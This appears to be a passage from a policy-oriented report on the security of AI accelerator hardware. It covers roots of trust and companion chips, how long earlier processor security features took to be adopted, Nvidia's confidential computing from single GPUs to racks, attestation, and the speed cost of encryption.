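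A small companion chip on the same board is cheaper because it can use an old node. In 2018, IBS put the design cost of a 28nm chip at about $51 million, and a simple security controller should cost less than a typical chip of that generation. Even at $51 million, the design cost would be about $10 per chip over 5 million units, or $2,550 per chip over 20,000. A respin needs masks that cost roughly $1 million instead of roughly $40 million, and it doesn't delay the accelerator.

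Companion chips are common in ordinary computing. Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module, which stores keys and records what software started, and Google puts its own Titan security chips on its server boards. A companion chip can check the accelerator's firmware and identity, and with suitable wiring it can stop the accelerator from starting. It cannot encrypt data inside the accelerator. Someone with the right equipment can also read or change the messages that cross the board between the two chips, unless both chips encrypt the link. A companion chip is therefore much better suited to secure boot and attestation than to protecting weights during use.

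Companies can also share the design work. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into a larger chip. It gives the chip an identity, measures the firmware at start-up and signs attestations. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open root of trust that can be a separate chip or a block inside another one.

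The designs are free to use, but each company still has to fit them into its own chip, verify the connections and pay for masks. The saving is greatest for a company that would otherwise design its own root of trust, but it is small compared with the $500 million for a whole accelerator. Neither design provides the encrypted memory or encrypted interconnect that confidential computing on a cluster requires.

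The main security benefit of an open design is that rivals and outside researchers can inspect it. Baker and colleagues want highly vetted open-source designs for confidential computing and tamper-proofing as well as secure boot. They list adoption in leading AI chips as a separate challenge. But a flaw in a shared design such as Caliptra could affect several manufacturers at once.

Free designs can still take years to reach production. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began manufacturing the first production OpenTitan chips in 2025, more than five years after the project was announced, and they were first used in Chromebook laptops. Caliptra has the backing of the companies that matter most for accelerators, but it is hard to tell from public information how many installed accelerators contain it.

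### Keys, assemblers and spares

A chip with a root of trust leaves the factory with a unique secret key. The manufacturer can generate the key on a protected server and write it into the chip during testing, or the chip can generate its own key and output only the public half for the manufacturer to sign. The second method is safer because no machine outside the chip ever holds the secret. Either way, the test line, which is often in a contractor's building, needs controlled access and a secure connection to the manufacturer's signing system. Someone who copied keys there could later impersonate genuine chips, even if the circuits were well designed.

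The chip then passes through several companies. OpenAI says that Broadcom implemented its Jalapeño accelerator and that Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the board and rack. At each handover, someone has to record which chip went onto which board and into which rack. Without these records, attestation can show that a chip is genuine, but not that it is the one the operator bought or that it is in the right place. CNAS says that governance through chips would also require a way to track who owns them.

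A companion chip complicates this because the assembler must link it to one particular accelerator. Otherwise, an attacker could move the chip to another board and use it to authenticate the wrong device. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne expect retrofitted parts to need additional supply-chain security because they are added after the accelerator has left the factory.

Replacing broken chips adds to the work for as long as the cluster runs. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* finds that defective chips get through manufacturing tests and into data centres at a rate at least ten times the industry's target. If 2% of the accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 need replacing each year, technicians swap five or six a day. The key service has to recognise each new chip and stop trusting the one it replaces. An operator can speed this up by registering spares in advance,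 but it then has to guard the storeroom as well as the cluster.

Spares are a greater burden for buyers of a special secure accelerator than for buyers of a standard one. Replacing a failed secure chip with a standard chip would leave part of the cluster unprotected, so buyers have to order enough spares at the start or pay the manufacturer to keep the product available. A larger initial order spreads the design cost over more chips, but the buyer pays for hardware that may sit in a warehouse for years.

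### Do chipmakers want to sell security?

Baker and colleagues argue that chipmakers have an incentive to put performance and early release ahead of security. They interviewed 18 experts, but the evidence for this claim is thin. One hardware security expert told them it was "very difficult" to convince hardware companies that they might need to give up some performance for security. The claim about early release rests on the report's own reasoning that fixing a vulnerability can delay a product.

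Other interviews support the broader complaint that security gets too little attention. Hardware security academics said that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Several experts wanted part of the chip reserved for security functions, because a simpler unit is easier to secure. Nvidia's GPUs instead used a processor with broader duties. Baker and colleagues also found that rewards for reporting even critical hardware flaws rarely exceeded $100,000, which is 0.02% of a $500 million design budget.

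Yet chipmakers have built security features that no law requires. Baker and colleagues themselves list Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the smaller British company Graphcore as having implemented or announced forms of confidential computing. Nvidia now advertises the encryption inside its Vera Rubin rack, and Apple advertises the privacy of its AI servers, which suggests that both companies expect customers to care about these features. The interviews took place in 2024, before the Rubin rack, so they may understate current demand.

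These observations are compatible if chipmakers mainly object to losing speed. A feature that customers can switch off, or that slows the chip very little, lets the manufacturer win security-conscious buyers without losing the others. Protection against someone who can open the case is harder to sell, because it may affect cooling, repairs and the shape of the board, and few customers ask for it. A better test of the incentive argument would be a manufacturer that knowingly released a slower or later accelerator for the sake of security, but the advertising contains no example of this.

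OpenAI's own chip suggests that customer demand may not be enough to bring security features to AI accelerators. In 2024, the company publicly asked for secure accelerators, putting trusted computing for them first in its list of security measures. When it unveiled its first accelerator, Jalapeño, two years later, it presented the chip mainly as a way to make AI faster and cheaper. It promoted the chip's performance per watt, low latency and fast development, and did not mention security. The chip may well have strong protection that OpenAI chose not to describe.

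Governments could make security features more profitable for chipmakers. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce promise companies better access to export markets if they build specified security features into their chips. The companies would pay for the engineering and recover the cost through sales that export controls would otherwise block, so the scheme would need no public money. This incentive would be weaker for a company that makes accelerators mainly for its own data centres. CNAS also suggests government-supported research in outside laboratories for work that chipmakers have little reason to fund, such as tamper-proof enclosures that several of them could use. The UK's research agency ARIA has funded some early work of this kind by commissioning Petrie and Aarne's study.

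## How long did earlier hardware security features take to come into use?

The history of security features in ordinary processors is mostly public, and it shows how long operating systems and programs can take to support a feature that chips already have. In some cases, a feature took longer to come into use after the first chips went on sale than it had taken to reach the market.

The five stages of deployment also apply to phones and PCs, but these devices don't work together as a cluster, so stage five here means that the feature is on by default in new machines. Most of the timelines start when a company first published its design. The company had decided to build the feature before then, so these timelines understate the full deployment lag.

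### Control-flow protection on Windows and Linux

Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) blocks a common way of hijacking a program. When a program calls a function, it stores the address it should return to, and an attacker who can overwrite that address can make the program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order. With CET, the processor keeps a second copy of each return address in a protected area of memory called a shadow stack, and stops the program if the two copies differ. CET also restricts where a program's jumps can land.

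Version 1.0 of Intel's CET specification dates from June 2016 (Ducklin, *Intel announces exploit busting features in its next processor chips*). Intel published the specification well before it had a chip to sell, to give software companies time to prepare (Garrison, *Intel CET Answers Call to Protect Against Common Malware Threats*). The first chip with CET, Tiger Lake, went on sale in autumn 2020.

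This head start worked for Windows, which had support ready in a December 2020 update. The following spring, Google (2021) turned shadow stacks on for most of the Chrome browser's processes, but not for those that handle websites' code. Other Windows programs opt in one at a time. Microsoft later extended the protection to the kernel, the core of the operating system, but its *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* still describes that version as off by default. Windows won't turn it on if the machine has an incompatible driver, such as one that scrambles its own control flow to hide how it works.

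Linux took longer. In February 2023, Intel's engineers were on the sixth version of their code, a series of 41 patches (Edgecombe, 2023, *Shadow stacks for userspace*). Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, rejected it for version 6.4 after finding problems. He accepted a cleaned-up version for Linux 6.6, according to Phoronix's *Intel Shadow Stack Finally Merged For Linux 6.6*. Linux 6.6 came out in October 2023, three years after the chips.

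Kernel support alone protected almost nobody. Linux programs start with the help of a shared C library, and its developers left CET off by default because some untested programs would crash, according to Phoronix's *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support*. In October 2025, the Linux kernel developer Peter Zijlstra checked his own computers and told the kernel mailing list that about half had CET and none seemed to be using shadow stacks for ordinary programs (Zijlstra, 2025).

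Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, has come closest to changing this. Its developers have compiled most of their software to be compatible with shadow stacks since 2018, two years before the first chip that supported them, according to the Fedora Project's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026). But if even one library that a program loads at start-up isn't marked as compatible, the whole program runs without a shadow stack, with no warning. If 99% of libraries were marked and a program loaded 50 of them at random, the chance that all 50 were marked would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

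A worse problem arises when a program starts with protection and later tries to load an unmarked plug-in, because the plug-in fails to load. This was the main worry when Fedora's steering committee considered the proposal in July 2026, on a ticket opened by amoloney (2026). Members expected trouble with Nvidia's drivers and with Python packages that users download themselves. One doubted that anything could stop users from saying "Fedora is broken". The proposers answered some objections with tests. They rebuilt more than 3,500 packages written in Rust, and only about 30 failed, all for unrelated reasons. The committee then approved the change by eight votes to none, but postponed it to Fedora 46, expected in spring 2027, on the condition that the Nvidia and Python problems are fixed by then.

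The time was spent finding old software that might break and getting its owners to fix it. Lost speed had little to do with the delay, as the Fedora proposal puts the slowdown at close to zero.

### Memory tagging on Android and the iPhone

Memory tagging catches programs that read or write the wrong part of memory, a very common source of security holes. The processor attaches a small tag to each block of memory a program requests, and any later access must carry the same tag. If an attacker makes the program access memory past the end of a block, or use a block it has already released, the tags will probably not match and the system can stop the program.

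Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phones, announced its Memory Tagging Extension in September 2018, in Gretton-Dann's *Arm A-Profile Architecture Developments 2018*. The first Arm processor designs to include it followed in May 2021, according to Arm's *Memory Safety*. Phone buyers could not get it until October 2023, when Google released the Pixel 8 with tagging only as an option for developers (Google, 2023).

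More than three years later, Google's version of Android still doesn't use memory tagging by default. Owners who choose Advanced Protection Mode get it for a small part of the system. Technical obstacles don't fully explain the delay. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, began using tagging across the operating system within weeks of the Pixel 8's launch, even though they control neither the chip nor the firmware. But their users chose the system for its security, and presumably tolerate an occasional broken app more readily than Google's customers would.

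The Pixel 11 launched in August 2026 without memory tagging, and the GrapheneOS developers thought Google had almost certainly cut the circuits to save money. Within days they reported that the hardware had at least minimal support, though it might be too slow to be of much use. By November they had tagging running on the phone at an acceptable speed, according to *GrapheneOS 支援 Pixel 11 的條件* (2026). Google's December update enabled it for everyone, according to Keverenge's *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (2026). The phone had remained at stage two for more than three months, with the circuits in place but no released firmware that could use them.

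According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the company's engineers found Arm's original memory-tagging design too weak to defend against live attacks, and worked with Arm on an improved specification, published in 2022. They calculated how much tag checking the operating system would need, designed the chip to handle it, and changed the software so that it needed fewer checks. A team of Apple's own hackers attacked the system from 2020 to 2025, starting with designs on paper and ending with prototype chips. Apple announced the result on 9 September 2025 (Privacy Guides, *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS*, 2025). Every iPhone 17 came with tagging permanently on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes.

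Android users had chips with memory tagging two years before iPhone users did, but Apple was the first large manufacturer to turn it on by default. Apple argues that its version is also stronger, citing published attacks that get around tagging on Pixel phones. Apple competes with Google, but the attacks came from outside researchers. GrapheneOS, which has no reason to favor Apple, also calls the iPhone version a high-quality implementation.

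Apple controls both the chip and the operating system on its phones, but it still didn't ship memory tagging until the iPhone 17, seven years after Arm announced it. Controlling both did let Apple finish the software before the chip went on sale. Apple was faster with pointer authentication, which adds a cryptographic signature to the addresses a program uses. It shipped that feature in 2018, about two years after Arm announced it. Apple doesn't control other companies' apps, which get memory tagging only if their developers opt in, and GrapheneOS notes that Apple warns those developers about speed and stability in its documentation.

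### SGX and CHERI

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program set up a small TEE, called an enclave, inside an ordinary processor. Intel described SGX publicly in 2013 and sold the first chips with it in 2015, so the hardware arrived quickly. But to use it, developers had to split their programs into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part outside, and few makers of consumer software had a reason to do so. The best-known use on home PCs was copy protection for 4K Blu-ray discs.

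Inverse's *Intel is cutting Blu-Ray support from next-gen processors* reports that Intel dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation Core chips, so Blu-ray discs that relied on it no longer played on new PCs. Researchers had found many flaws in SGX by then, but Intel kept it in its Xeon server chips, according to Maruccia (2023), in *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*, so the flaws can't fully explain the decision. Cloud companies had paying customers for SGX enclaves, while most PC owners had never heard of them. The Linux kernel gained built-in support for SGX only in February 2021, around the time the feature was disappearing from consumer chips.

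The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began work on a more ambitious design, CHERI, in 2010. In an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that gives a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a "capability", which also records how much memory the program may access from that location and how it may use that memory. The hardware enforces these limits, and software cannot forge a capability. But a capability takes twice as much space as an ordinary pointer, and developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes rewrite parts of them.

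Arm built a CHERI test processor called Morello, and researchers received the first boards in January 2022. In 2023, Codasip announced a commercial CHERI processor design that other chipmakers could license. CHERI took twelve years to go from first idea to test chip, but for most of that time it was a research project that nobody had promised to sell. Its timeline is a better guide to how long the sealed devices and tamper-proof enclosures proposed for AI might take than to the time needed for an extra circuit block in next year's accelerator.

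### The chip that Windows 11 required

Manufacturers began putting early versions of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a companion chip that stores a PC's keys, in business computers in the early 2000s. It remained an optional extra for more than a decade. The current version, TPM 2.0, dates from 2014. From July 2016, Microsoft required makers of new Windows 10 PCs to include TPM 2.0 and switch it on. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires it on every PC.

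PC makers had to add TPMs by the date Microsoft set because they need Windows. Microsoft had this power even though it makes no PCs apart from its own Surface range, and doesn't make most of the chips in PCs. Programs that ignore the TPM run as before, so the rule was much easier to impose than a rule that every program must work with shadow stacks. Other companies could then build on the TPM. Many video games now use it to prevent cheating, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024).

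Windows 11's TPM requirement did little for old machines, since many PCs could not meet the rules for Windows 11 and Microsoft kept supporting Windows 10 until October 2025. The requirement also didn't ensure that anyone checks what the TPM records. Microsoft points out that PCs from thousands of manufacturers produce a huge number of different software fingerprints at start-up, so it is hard to tell which are right for a given PC. A cluster operator with thousands of identical servers would find it much easier to tell.

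### Before the chip and after it

| Feature | Announced | In shipped silicon | Supported by released software | Switched on by someone | On by default | Years before silicon | Years after silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET on Windows | June 2016 | Autumn 2020 | December 2020 | Spring 2021 (Chrome) | Not yet (programs opt in, kernel version off) | 4.3 | 6.2 so far |
| CET on Fedora Linux | June 2016 | Autumn 2020 | October 2023 (kernel) | By hand only | Planned for spring 2027 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
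| Memory tagging on Google's Android | September 2018 | October 2023 | October 2023 (for developers) | 2025 (Advanced Protection Mode) | Not yet | 5.1 | 3.2 so far |
| Memory tagging on the iPhone | September 2018 | September 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 | 7.0 | 0 |
| SGX on consumer PCs | 2013 | 2015 | About 2016 | By 2017 | Never | 2 | Withdrawn after 5–6 |
| CHERI | 2010 (project began) | January 2022 (test chip) | Research software | Research trials | Not in mainstream phones or PCs | 12 | 4.9 so far |
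| TPM 2.0 on Windows PCs | 2014 | By 2015 | By 2015 | By 2015 | July 2016 (new PCs) | 1 or less | 1–2 |

If Fedora keeps to its plan, CET will have taken almost 11 years to go from publication to default use there, and about 60% of that time will have come after the first chip was available. On the iPhone, the whole delay for memory tagging came before the chip was available. TPM 2.0's adoption looks fast partly because the industry had already worked with earlier versions for a decade.

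Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for a new accelerator feature has no separate allowance for late software. A software delay would overlap with chip replacement, because operators keep buying new chips while developers finish the software. If the software were ready after about 2.4 years, when 90% of the world's AI computing power could already have the feature, operators could switch it on almost everywhere. If the software were delayed by 6.6 years, as Fedora's was, the feature would take 7.6 to 10.6 years to come into use, including Petrie and Aarne's 1 to 4 years for design, however fast operators replaced their chips.

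There are good reasons to expect AI clusters to adopt security features faster than phones and PCs did. Microsoft and Google have to keep programs working that were written by millions of outside developers, some of whom have gone out of business. A large AI company runs far fewer programs, wrote many of them itself, and can test them all together on a few kinds of machine. It is also a big enough customer to demand fixes from its suppliers. Old devices also remain a large share of phones and PCs for longer, because sales of these devices are not growing nearly as fast as sales of AI chips. The table leaves out this delay, since it stops at default use on new machines.

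These cases are few, and not all of them resemble the features AI developers want. The TPM is a better comparison for secure boot than CET or memory tagging, because those two change how almost every program runs, while secure boot runs before programs start. Confidential computing is closest to SGX, but newer versions protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers don't have to split their programs into protected and unprotected parts.

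AI companies still depend on other people's code. The two things Fedora's committee wanted fixed, Nvidia's drivers and downloaded Python packages, are basic to machine learning. The Fedora proposal also called for tests of AMD's software for running machine learning on its GPUs, because some of that software's libraries might lack the compatibility mark.

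## How did Nvidia's confidential computing grow from one chip to a rack?

Nvidia's release notes show when each part of its confidential computing became usable. The feature first protected a single GPU, then a server with eight GPUs, and Nvidia has announced it for a rack of 72. The hardware has usually reached customers well before the software that uses it.

### One H100 at a time

Researchers proposed confidential computing for GPUs before Nvidia sold it. Graviton (2018) proposed changing the part of a GPU that processes commands, but its designers could test the idea only in emulation because Nvidia's chips are proprietary, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia reportedly began its own research around 2019, after a request from one customer. If that date is right, the circuits took about three years to reach the first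 H100 buyers in the third quarter of 2022. This matches the three years Petrie and Aarne cite for a major architecture change.

Those first buyers could not yet use the feature. Nvidia opened it for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024, according to the revision history of its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). General release therefore came about 18 months after the first sales.

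Customers also needed a server with a supported CPU. The GPU's protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. For the 2024 release, Nvidia supported two generations of AMD server processors but only one from Intel, Emerald Rapids. An H100 paired with the previous Intel generation, Sapphire Rapids, had the necessary circuits but no supported way to use them. Even on supported processors, customers had to run modified versions of the Linux kernel.

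When turned on, the feature encrypts everything that crosses PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU. Each message also carries a tag that reveals tampering, and the sender and receiver both count messages. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it, decryption fails because the receiver's count has advanced.

The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. The H100 blocks outside access to a protected region, which can take up about 90% of its memory, but doesn't encrypt it. To read that region directly, an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe the wiring between the processor and its memory stacks. Nvidia excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. The RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper Blackwell product, has its memory outside the GPU, and Nvidia encrypts the traffic to that memory, according to its August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025).

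Nvidia publishes little about how this works internally. Gu and others at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepting calls to the encryption library and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. A second paper from the same team, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), traces much of the system's complexity to compatibility. Nvidia had to fit protection around several older ways of moving data between CPU and GPU, each with its own format, so that customers wouldn't have to change their programs.

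The same paper describes some gaps. On one channel, commands were signed, but certain pointers and status signals were neither signed nor encrypted. Someone who controlled the server could read or alter those fields, although the GPU would still reject a forged command. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. The need to find and protect every path helps explain why the software took so long after the chip was finished.

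### Eight GPUs in one server

Until 2025, a confidential virtual machine could have only one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, a small fraction of the largest models. Confidential computing was therefore of little use to the companies with the most valuable weights.

In 2025, Nvidia released a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100s or H200s. One confidential virtual machine receives all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, according to Nvidia's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*. Data between the CPU and the GPUs stays encrypted, but Nvidia removed encryption from the NVLink connections between GPUs to improve performance. Anyone who could tap those links or take over a switch could therefore read or change the intermediate results of the computation.

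This probably explains why Nvidia requires the whole server to be assigned to one virtual machine. If two customers shared the switches, each one's unencrypted data would pass through equipment that also served the other.

In August 2025, the mode also required air-cooled servers with exactly this layout and Nvidia's own library for communication between GPUs. It could not change encryption keys while running, so an operator who wanted new keys had to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. If a long job used up the supply of message numbers, the program would crash.

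The IBM and Ohio State team had a test machine with eight H100s, but it did not support the multi-GPU mode when they wrote their paper, so they tested one GPU. Protected PCIe requires newer GPU firmware, a newer driver and a newer version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. By the time Nvidia had all of these ready, the H100 had been on the market for nearly three years and Nvidia was already selling the next generation.

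That generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink. The August 2025 white paper says Nvidia "currently supports" up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, with encrypted links between them. But the software did not yet provide this feature. The release notes from the same month allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine and described this limit as temporary.

The missing software arrived within the next few months. On 3 March 2026, the cloud company Corvex completed a production deployment on eight-GPU B200 servers with encrypted GPU-to-GPU links, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026). That summary appears to rest on Corvex's own account, but Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* also lists the B200 for multi-GPU use.

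| Configuration | CPU memory | CPU–GPU link | GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Isolated, not encrypted | Not used |
| Eight H100s or H200s | Encrypted | Encrypted | Isolated, not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Eight B200s | Encrypted | Encrypted | Isolated | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin rack, as announced | Protected | Encrypted | Protected | Encrypted within the rack |

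### Who checks the server before the weights arrive?

An eight-GPU Hopper server has twelve Nvidia devices to attest: the eight GPUs and four switches. The switches need attestation because they carry unencrypted data. The CPU produces a separate signed report about the confidential virtual machine.

The owner of the weights should check the virtual machine first, because the program that checks the GPUs, called the verifier, runs inside it. Gu and colleagues traced what the verifier does with each GPU:

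1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. They connect a secret key in the chip, burned in at the factory, to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver is malicious, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
2. It requests a signed report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a setting, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
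3. It downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct fingerprints for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
4. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work before then.

For eight GPUs, the verifier checks 512 records, plus whatever the switches report. A GPU in developer mode, which leaves performance counters on, fails the check. Nvidia also doesn't support running only some of a server's GPUs in confidential mode.

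The key service can release the decryption key once every check has passed, as in Nvidia's design for containers (packaged programs that an operator can move between servers).

Nvidia publishes the correct fingerprints for its own devices, so operators avoid much of the trouble that Microsoft has with PCs. But customers must trust Nvidia to say which chips are genuine, which certificates are still valid and which firmware is good. VentureBeat reports that in a survey of organisations by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from GPUs.

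### Waiting for Linux and the CPU makers

Encryption between the CPU and the GPU works on all these servers, but it reduces speed somewhat. The CPU does not let outside devices read a confidential virtual machine's memory, so software encrypts the data and copies it into an unprotected area, called the bounce buffer, for the GPU to fetch.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard, instead lets the GPU into the virtual machine's trusted environment. Once the virtual machine has established that it can trust the GPU, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the link in hardware. Gu and colleagues point out that this approach would also simplify the software and reduce the risk that developers leave some data unprotected.

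TDISP needs support from several companies at once. The CPU must support it, and in 2023 Intel and AMD published their designs for this, TDX Connect and SEV-TIO respectively. The GPU must support it too, and Hopper doesn't. Any switch between the CPU and GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. The Linux kernel has to manage all of these parts together, and Nvidia's firmware and driver have to use TDISP.

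Software was the last of these to arrive. Linux gained its first support for authenticating devices and encrypting the PCIe link in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. Nvidia's driver 590 still used bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia's recommended setup for confidential containers used Linux 6.17 on the server and 6.18.5 inside the virtual machine, both older than 6.19. Customers who used that setup were presumably still using bounce buffers, about two years after Nvidia sold its first B200s.

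TDISP has not delayed the basic protection, because the bounce buffer does the same job more slowly. Support in standard Linux mattered more for getting started. In 2024, customers needed modified kernels for both AMD and Intel servers. By August 2025, only Intel servers still needed one. The current container setup uses the standard kernel of Ubuntu 25.10, a common version of Linux, for both. A standard kernel is much easier to keep up to date across thousands of servers.

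### From eight GPUs to 72

Nvidia announced confidential computing for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026. The rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Arm-compatible Vera CPUs, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. On its product page, Nvidia promises a "unified security domain" that spans the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat gives the rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 260 terabytes per second, twice that of the previous rack, and the encryption has to run at that full rate.

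Nvidia makes both the CPU and the GPU in this rack, so it depends less on Intel's and AMD's schedules. Its position is somewhat like Apple's with the iPhone, except that Nvidia's customers run Linux and cloud companies' software, which Nvidia doesn't control.

The cloud company CoreWeave had made Vera Rubin racks available to customers by 1 October 2026, as Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. Google planned to make its version generally available in Europe in November, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026). It is less clear whether customers could turn on confidential computing across these racks.

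On 21 October 2026, Nvidia extended confidential computing to more systems and launched a version called Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means that a customer runs its own software directly on a whole machine, without the cloud company's virtual machines. Nvidia aims this version at AI developers who want to run their models in other companies' data centres. It would be particularly useful abroad, where, as elsiejang1 points out, local employees, data-centre operators and governments add to the risk.

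The newly supported systems included the Grace Blackwell NVL72 (the rack before Vera Rubin) and eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Sina's report does not mention the Vera Rubin rack among them. On its product page in December 2026, Nvidia advertised rack-wide protection for Vera Rubin and named Rubin as a supported platform, but referred customers to a separate list for the exact configurations.

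Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers the container version, was much shorter at the end of November. It listed the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, with AMD or Intel processors. It left out racks, Arm processors, Rubin GPUs and the B300. The B300 made up most of Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025, and an April 2026 draft of the list had included it. Bare metal and virtual machines may have longer lists, so the container list doesn't prove that the Vera Rubin rack was unsupported. But a customer planning to use the rack in December 2026 would have needed more information than the product page gave.

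The October announcement included the Grace Blackwell rack, even though its Grace CPUs are Arm processors and Nvidia's 2025 white paper required Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. According to the earlier forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, Nvidia's small desktop computer, which combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU, does not support confidential computing, but this limit is specific to that chip. Bare metal may have made the rack easier to support because it removes the cloud company's virtual-machine software from the design. However, exclusive use of the machine does not protect the CPU's memory from someone with physical access, so "supported" may cover different threats on a Grace rack than on an Intel or AMD server.

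| Configuration | First hardware sold | Software support | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Third quarter of 2022 | Released February 2024 | About 18 months |
| Eight H100s | Third quarter of 2022 | Released 2025 | Nearly 3 years |
| One B200 | Late 2024 | Released by August 2025 | 10 months at most |
| Eight B200s, encrypted NVLink | Late 2024 | In use by March 2026 | 17 months at most |
| TDISP on Blackwell | Late 2024 | Not in the container setup of November 2026 | About 2 years so far |
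| Grace Blackwell rack | Around the start of 2025 | Announced October 2026 | Over 1½ years |
| Eight Rubin GPUs, x86 CPUs | Second half of 2026 | Announced October 2026 | A few months at most |
| Vera Rubin rack | Second half of 2026 | Advertised, but missing from the October announcement and the container list | Unclear |

Software for servers has come out sooner after the chips with each generation, probably in part because Nvidia could reuse the drivers and attestation tools it had built for Hopper. Software for racks has been slower. The October entries are based on a press announcement, which is weaker evidence than release notes with version numbers.

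### Has anyone trained a frontier model this way?

Nvidia describes a protected area that ends at the edge of one rack, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs fills 139 racks of 72. Traffic between racks goes over an ordinary data-centre network. Large training runs usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential computing is meant to block that kind of access by outside devices. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing and did not include it among the features it might enable later.

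Without GPUDirect RDMA, data has to leave the GPU through the bounce buffer, enter the CPU's protected memory and be encrypted again for the network. That is tolerable for an inference service that fits in one server and mostly exchanges short questions and answers. In training, GPUs repeatedly exchange large amounts of data, so the detour would slow the work far more. Nvidia may have found a solution for Rubin, but its published claims about encrypted links are about links inside the rack.

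The customers that Nvidia names mostly use the feature to run finished models. Apple plans to use Nvidia GPUs for inference in its Private Cloud Compute service. The voice-AI company Deepgram protects its weights and customers' audio during inference, and Dell and SpaceXAI protect models that run on business customers' own premises. Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service. Nvidia says the feature can also protect training data, but none of these examples is a frontier training run. Developers rarely publish their security settings, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that no such run has happened. The feature's incompatibility with GPUDirect RDMA is a stronger reason to doubt that anyone had trained a frontier model with it, at least up to the end of 2025.

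## How much speed does the protection cost?

Nvidia's confidential computing mainly slows the movement of data and commands between protected areas and hardly slows the arithmetic inside a GPU, so the loss depends on how often a program moves data and commands. In tests from 2026, Blackwell GPUs lost from about 1% to more than half of their speed when generating text. In training tests, the losses ranged from about 10% to 32%.

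### The detour through the bounce buffer

Without protection, a GPU fetches data straight from the CPU's memory. With protection on, current Intel and AMD servers send the data through the bounce buffer instead:

1. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the data on a CPU core.
2. The driver puts the encrypted data in the bounce buffer. Someone who controls the server can look there but will find only encrypted data.
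3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
4. The GPU decrypts the data, checks it for tampering and stores it in its protected memory.

Results return by the same route. The CPU must also protect the commands it sends, and one step of a model's work can involve hundreds or thousands of them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists encrypted transfers and slower commands as the main causes of slowdown on Hopper GPUs.

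Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, timed these operations on Blackwell B300s.

| Operation | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Start one function on the GPU | 7.4 microseconds | 26 microseconds |
| Start a function and wait for it to finish | 14 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Copy to the GPU from "pinned" memory | 55.7 GB per second | 4–11 GB per second |
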